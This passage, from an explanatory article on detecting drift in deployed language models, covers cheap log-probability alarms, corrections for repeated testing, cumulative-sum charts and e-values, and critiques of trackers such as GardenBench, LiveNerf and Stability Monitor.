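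Some of the incidents at Anthropic would also have gone undetected. A one-letter prompt sent through the API could not have triggered the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in resumed Claude Code sessions. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, there was an 82% chance that none of 24 hourly requests would be misrouted, and a single misrouted request would barely have changed the average.

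Providers can also remove access to log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI set a 16-token minimum on output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests more expensive there.

A test can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, since new chips or serving software can shift the probabilities without making the replies any worse. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose every systematic change, because any of them can affect whether researchers can reproduce a result. That is a good argument for disclosure, but a company that uses a model to summarise invoices still needs to know which alarms it can ignore.

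### A cheap alarm, then a task suite

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log probabilities as a first line of defence, with a more thorough investigation after each alarm. A task suite can provide much of that investigation, but only if the tester prepares for it, because the old model may no longer be available once the alarm sounds:

1. Run the full suite at the start and store every reply.
2. Run the cheap test every hour or every day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a version that accumulates evidence over time.
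3. After an alarm, check that the difference persists, then run the suite again with the same settings.
4. Compare the old and new replies item by item, using the McNemar test for right-or-wrong scores, and look at each category separately.
5. Store the new replies as the next baseline.

At the prices in the TinyChange study, ten replies to each of the 100 algebra questions cost about 37 cents. A year of hourly log-probability checks, plus one baseline run of the suite and one repeat after an alarm, would therefore cost less than a dollar, compared with $332 for sending the algebra questions every hour. The alarm also dates the change to within a day or so, which helps the tester match it with a provider's changelog or users' complaints.

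A test for any change in outputs can also detect changes that the suite misses. In the experiment with poisonous fish recipes, a log-probability test would probably have detected that fine-tuning had changed the model, even if the suite had no questions about fishing, but it couldn't have shown that the change had anything to do with fish.

If the alarm goes off but the suite's scores show no change, the change in the model may be harmless or may lie outside what the suite covers. The tester can then write new questions, but will have no replies from the old model for comparison. It therefore makes sense to store replies at the start to a much wider range of prompts than the tester plans to score regularly. Collecting them once is inexpensive, and they don't need to be scored unless there is an alarm.

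## Repeated testing of deployed models over time

A check that runs every day makes 365 comparisons a year, and some of them will look like changes by chance. The usual tests for comparing two versions limit false alarms to 5%, but only for a single comparison. If a model never changes and a tester runs thirty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

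The tester should expect about 18 false alarms over a year, and someone who monitors 25 models with three suites each should expect nearly four a day.

Daily tests are rarely independent, because each one compares a new score with the same baseline. If the baseline is a single day's run, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is about 50%, lower than it would be with independent tests, but the false alarms come in clusters. A baseline score that is high by chance makes every later day look worse, so repeated alarms over a week seem much more convincing than they should.

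Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a test meant for one sample will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model if testers keep repeating it. Li measured how often this happens when testers monitor a model judge by running a simple significance test on a rolling window after every new score. On streams of scores with no change, this common practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another.

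The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With thirty tests, each one needs a p-value of 0.0017 or less. The minimum detectable change rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 4.0, so the suite needs twice as many items to detect the same change. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026) compared five drift detectors and found that the correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes. The correction also treats each day separately, so it doesn't combine the evidence from a small decline that lasts for weeks.

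### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up small shortfalls over time. Let x_i be the score on day i, μ₀ the baseline average, and σ the standard deviation of daily scores when nothing has changed. To look for declines, the tester updates a running total C each day:

$$C_i = \max\!\left(0,\; C_{i-1} + \frac{\mu_0 - x_i}{\sigma} - k\right)$$

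The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k makes the total shrink on ordinary days, and the floor at zero stops a run of good days from hiding a later decline. A second total with the sign reversed detects improvements. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, advises setting k to half the shift the tester wants to detect, measured in standard deviations.

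In this invented run, the baseline is 80%, σ is 1 percentage point, k is 0.5 and h is 5. The model gets worse on day 5.

| Day | Score | Points below baseline | Running total C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 79.1% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 80.3% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 79.7% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 78.2% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 77.9% | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 79.2% | 0.8 | 3.7 |
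| 9 | 78.4% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 78.1% | 1.9 | 6.2 (alarm) |

Testers who judge days one at a time usually set the limit at three standard deviations below the baseline, and no single day here falls that low. The total was last at zero on day 4, so the tester can guess that the change happened on day 5.

With these settings, a cumulative sum chart that monitors changes in both directions raises a false alarm about once in 465 observations, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. It detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 observations. Checking each observation separately against the three-standard-deviation limit takes 44 and raises slightly more false alarms. Separate checks are faster only for large shifts. They detect a shift of three standard deviations after 2.0 observations on average, compared with 2.6 for the cumulative sum chart.

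These figures assume that the tester knows the baseline exactly. If the estimated baseline is half a standard deviation too high, an unchanged model appears to have declined by that amount, and the chart raises a false alarm about every 38 days. A baseline averaged over only four days will be at least this far off about a third of the time, so it is worth collecting several weeks of scores before monitoring begins.

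### E-values

E-values let a tester check the evidence at any time and stop whenever they like. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, which here means that the model hasn't changed. An e-value is like the factor by which a gambler multiplies their money in a supposedly fair game. If that factor is twenty, the game probably isn't fair.

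The tester multiplies successive e-values to get a running product M. As long as each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier results, Ville's inequality limits the chance that M ever gets large by luck:

$$\Pr\!\left(\sup_t M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha, \qquad M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} e_i$$

A tester who raises an alarm when M reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if they check every hour for years.

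The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains. Suppose an unchanged model gets 80% of randomly drawn items right, and the tester is worried about a fall to 70%. A right answer has an e-value of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and a wrong answer 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If nothing has changed, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, as the definition requires. After a real fall to 70%, the product of the e-values typically grows by about 3% per reply and reaches 20 after roughly 110 replies.

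The weakness of this method is that the product shrinks while the model stays the same. After 1,000 uneventful replies it will typically be below one hundred-billionth, and it will take about another 1,000 replies to detect a fall that happens then. *E-detectors* (2022) combines e-values with cumulative sums to avoid this. One version stops the product from carrying over a value below 1:

$$M_t = e_t \cdot \max(1,\, M_{t-1})$$

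Written in logarithms, this is very similar to Page's rule. The guarantee is weaker, because it sets a minimum for the average time until a false alarm instead of limiting the chance of ever having one. With a threshold of 10,000, that average is at least 10,000 replies, and the fall to 70% takes about 330 replies to detect, however late it happens. Under the stronger guarantee, the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

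In Li's trials, an e-value monitor raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and detected each of three changes to a judge in 97% of runs on the first dataset. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the cumulative-sum chart, also raised few false alarms, but it detected the subtlest change in only 8% of runs on that dataset. On the second dataset, it detected that change in 40% of runs, compared with 83% for the e-value monitor.

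### Fingerprints that accumulate evidence

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* applies e-values to commercial endpoints. Its system, Stability Monitor, works as follows:

1. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint 800 requests drawn from a fixed set of prompts, each with a reply of a few tokens.
2. It converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text.
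3. For each prompt, it measures the energy distance between the baseline vectors X and the new vectors Y, and adds up the results:

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y'\rVert$$

4. It calculates a p-value with a permutation test, then uses e-values to combine this with the p-values since the baseline.
5. When the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

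Here X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from the same sources as X and Y, and the distance is zero if the two sources have the same distribution. A standard way to convert a p-value into an e-value is e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, so two in a row multiply to 25 and raise an alarm at a threshold of 20. Eighteen p-values of 0.17, none close to significant, give e-values that multiply to more than 30.

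To validate Stability Monitor, the team changed a model on their own server while the system took hourly fingerprints. It detected changes of model family, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect, which illustrates why accumulating evidence helps. Each change produced one alarm, and the endpoint then looked stable against its new baseline.

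The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate over a long period without changes. That rate matters because all the p-values since the last alarm use the same baseline fingerprint, so an unusual baseline lowers all of them together. Multiplying the e-values could then violate the condition Ville's inequality requires, and the paper doesn't explain how it deals with this.

In November 2025, the system detected no change in Moonshot's own endpoint for its Kimi K2 model, but nearly every fingerprint of the same model at another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm. DeepInfra may have been making constant changes or sending requests to a varying mixture of servers. In December, the provider Parasail confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

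### GardenBench and its daily rankings

Chance variation also affects public trackers that score answers. GardenBench, built by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, gives models about 105 everyday tasks, such as naming a bird from a photograph or finding a route on a transit map. (The paper gives both 105 and 102 as the number of tasks, and its table of suites adds up to 107.) Each model attempts each task once, and software checks whether its answer exactly matches the stored one. Testing all the models once costs less than $50.

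From 17 to 31 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. If the items are independent and count equally, the standard error of a single run at 72% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{105}} \approx 4.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The score is the average of eleven suite scores, so an item in a smaller suite counts more. One item in the five-item suite is worth 1.8 points, while one in a twelve-item suite is worth less than 0.8.

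Because every run uses the same questions, the daily noise is smaller than 4.4 points and depends on how many items a model answers inconsistently. Suppose the result is a coin toss on a fifth of the items and never varies on the rest. The standard deviation is then about 2.2 points for one model's daily score and 3.1 points for the gap between two such models. If GPT-5.6 Sol were truly 1 point better than GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 would still score higher on 37% of days, even if neither model changed.

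Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead on 17 August and GPT-5.5 was ahead on 23 and 26 August. They conclude that daily fluctuations "suggest that models may both progress and degrade post-deployment". The paper includes no significance tests or standard errors, and an unchanged pair of models would produce swaps like these. Neither model ran every day, according to the paper's schedule, so there is less evidence for this pair than "daily" implies.

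The same objection applies to a result from the July trial, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly from 26 to 27 July. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The two events could be connected, but the trial ended on 28 July, too soon to tell whether the drop would last or was limited to one day.

Running the whole benchmark twice in one day would be a valuable null test. It would cost less than $50 extra and show how much the scores vary when there has been almost no time for a change. Averaging scores over longer periods would also help. With the same invented noise, comparing one fortnight of daily runs with the next would detect a change of about 2.3 points in a model. GardenBench could therefore produce useful evidence of drift, although its daily rankings do not provide it.

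### LiveNerf's frozen panel

LiveNerf tracks a single model, Claude Opus 5.5, and its author set in advance the rule for declaring a change. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes screening 2,336 questions from science, mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, with four attempts at each. Opus 5.5 was always right or always wrong on about 97% of them. The tracker kept 78 questions with mixed results and has run them, along with 12 control questions, every day since 24 September, about two and a half days after the model's launch.

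Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Each change from the baseline had a standard error of 1.8 points, so neither is evidence of drift. That standard error implies daily noise of about 4 points, which explains the swings from day to day. Making only two comparisons, each at 99% confidence, keeps the overall risk of a false alarm to about 2%, but it means the tracker can take ten days or more to report a change.

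The minimum detectable change is about 6.6 points per window. Kaplan notes that none of the earlier studies of drift in deployed models gives the resolution of its measurement, so publishing this figure is an improvement. The panel is a small and unusually sensitive part of the original set, so the measurement is less coarse than it may sound. If scores on the other questions didn't change, a 6.6-point fall on the panel would be a fall of only 0.2 points across all 2,336 questions.

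NinjaHawk also made three deliberate changes to see whether the panel would detect them. The last column below estimates the chance that a ten-day window would flag each one, if the measured difference in accuracy were exactly right:

| Deliberate change | Accuracy (standard error) | Output tokens | Chance of detection by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort | −4.2 points (3.9) | −26% | 40% |
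| Low instead of high reasoning effort | −8.3 points (4.5) | −62% | 98% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 points (6.3) | about −23% | 32% |

None of the three accuracy differences was statistically significant, even at the usual 95% level. The estimates in the last column are therefore rough, but they suggest that measuring accuracy on this panel would often fail to detect a switch to the older model. One reason may be that the panel leaves out the questions that Opus 5.5 always gets right, where an older model's accuracy could drop the most.

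Reply length was much better evidence than the accuracy scores against an unannounced cut to medium effort. The daily runs had a median of 588 output tokens in the first window, 606 in the second and 594 in the third, whereas such a cut should have lowered the median by about a quarter.

A review of 80 candidate questions, two of which NinjaHawk later excluded, found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Choosing questions with mixed results tends to select flawed ones, because a model may alternate between two defensible answers. If eight of the remaining 78 keys are wrong, and a better model gives those wrong answers less often, the panel will understate a real change by about a fifth. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged and published the problems with an analysis of their effect. This was the right choice, because removing questions after seeing the results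 would have made the comparison much harder to trust.

When the post appeared on 27 October, LiveNerf had 34 consecutive days of data and was partway through its third comparison window. NinjaHawk had extended the series from 30 days to 45.

### When the measurement itself drifts

The longer a tracker runs, the more likely something other than the model will change. For example, questions can leak into training data. LiveNerf's questions come from well-known benchmarks. GardenBench keeps its items private, but every run sends the prompts to the providers. A leak can't affect a model whose weights stay fixed, so it matters mainly when a provider trains the model further or replaces it, which is also when testers most want a fair comparison.

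Like model judges, testing tools can change. A new version of the testing software may send a different system prompt or extract answers differently. LiveNerf avoids this by using one fixed version of Claude Code with fixed settings, but it could therefore miss a change to the product's defaults, such as the lower reasoning effort that Claude Code's users complained about in spring 2026.

Moving baselines can hide a decline. Suppose a model's score falls by half a point every week, and a tracker compares each week's score with the previous week's and raises an alarm if it has dropped by 2 points or more. The model could lose 26 points in a year without an alarm.

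AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a commercial tracker with two kinds of moving baseline. An hourly check compares recent scores with those of the previous week and closes an incident when the difference disappears. If a model got permanently worse, the incident would close within about a week because the lower scores would have become the baseline. The check is meant to detect sudden collapses, and in a replay of past data it detected all 22 artificial drops in score from 100 to 50, with a median delay of four hours.

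To detect slower declines, the tracker runs a Page–Hinkley test on each model's daily median scores. The test adds up how far each day's score falls below the average of all days so far, minus a daily tolerance of 0.01. For coding and reasoning, it raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.30. With noiseless scores between 0 and 1, a permanent fall of 0.05 after ten days of history takes about 16 days to detect. A permanent fall of 0.02 at the same point never triggers an alarm, because the average drops close to the new scores before the total reaches 0.30. A longer history makes the test more sensitive.

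On 8 November 2026, none of the tracker's 75 detectors, covering 25 models, had fired. This is reasonable evidence against large, lasting declines since each detector last started, but weak evidence against small ones. AI Stupid Level also chose the detectors' constants by trying them on past scores, so that ordinary fluctuations would not trigger them. Any real declines in those scores could have been mistaken for ordinary fluctuations.

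Fixed baselines may be inadequate for deployed agents that learn or face changing inputs (*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, 2026). After one known change, comparisons with a fixed baseline keep triggering the same alarm and can hide a second change. A tester can keep two baselines, one from the start of the series and one updated only after a confirmed change.

### Frozen items, refreshed items and anchors

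Frozen test items are better than refreshed ones for detecting change, because a tester can compare replies to the same questions. But they can leak, and they become too easy or stop resembling what people ask. Refreshed items avoid these problems but make it harder to tell changes in the model from changes in the questions.

As a compromise, the tester can keep some questions, called anchor items, and replace the rest. Suppose that in June a model scores 72% on the anchors and 70% on the other questions. In September, after the tester has replaced the other questions, the model scores 71% on the anchors and 64% on the new ones. The anchor score fell by only 1 point, so about 5 points of the 6-point fall probably come from the new questions being harder.

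This reasoning holds only if an update affects the anchors and the other items equally, and it needs many anchors. If 10% of the anchors flip between runs, the change measured on 50 of them has a standard error of 4.5 points. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 1,000 anchors. When the old model is still available, running both sets of questions on it for a few weeks is better because it measures the difference in difficulty directly.

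The same warning applies to the stored, human-scored replies that Li uses as anchors to check a judge. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 new replies, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the tested system. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five replies, it made no such mistakes on that dataset. Li warns that the human scores can become outdated if people's standards change, and suggests refreshing them periodically.

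An unchanged control model can reveal faults in the testing tools. The tester downloads an open model, keeps its weights and serving software fixed, and runs it through the same suite and scorer as the commercial model. If the commercial model's score falls by 3 points and the control's falls by 2.5, the scorer or testing software is the likely cause. Subtracting the control's change corrects for this, but it increases the standard error by about 40% if the control is equally noisy. A control can't reveal whether the suite's questions have leaked into the commercial model's training data, since the control's own weights don't change. To detect leaks, the tester needs fresh questions of the same kind. If a newly updated model improves on the suite's original questions but not on the fresh ones, it has probably seen the original ones in training.

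### Users' complaints as evidence

User complaints cover things that no tracker tests, including long sessions, unusual requests and the product around the model. Users have often noticed serving faults before a company's own tests detected them. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that complaints about declining quality often prove unfounded, but describes a case in August 2025 when a faulty upgrade of the serving software affected some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Even if that fault had cut average accuracy by 10 points while it lasted, it would have lowered a ten-day average by only 2.4 points, well below what LiveNerf can detect.

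Complaints are hard to interpret mainly because users also complain about models that haven't changed. If a model fails on 7% of requests at random, the first four requests of the day will all fail for about 24 in every million users. Those users have good reason to be annoyed, and if a few of them post online, it can look like a trend. Users who had an ordinary day rarely post about it. NinjaHawk describes a familiar pattern in which people praise a new model for a week or two and then start to complain. A real decline could cause this, but so could harder requests, fading novelty or a popular post that prompts others to look for faults.

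A count of complaints is therefore more useful as a series over time than as a total. A provider can divide complaints by the number of active users and track the rate on a cumulative-sum chart. A viral post would still raise the rate, so a jump is a reason to run tests but doesn't show by itself that the model has changed. Complaints that cluster on one product, platform or kind of request help testers decide where to look.

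User complaints are most useful when they include a prompt that other people can run. Even then, a failure today shows a change only if someone knows how the model used to respond. Suppose a user says that a prompt worked last month and fails now. If the model has always succeeded on it half the time, a quarter of all pairs of runs will show a success followed by a failure by chance. A tester who has stored many old replies to similar prompts can check the claim against them. Without stored replies, the tester can still add the prompt to the suite and run it many times to create a baseline for the next complaint.
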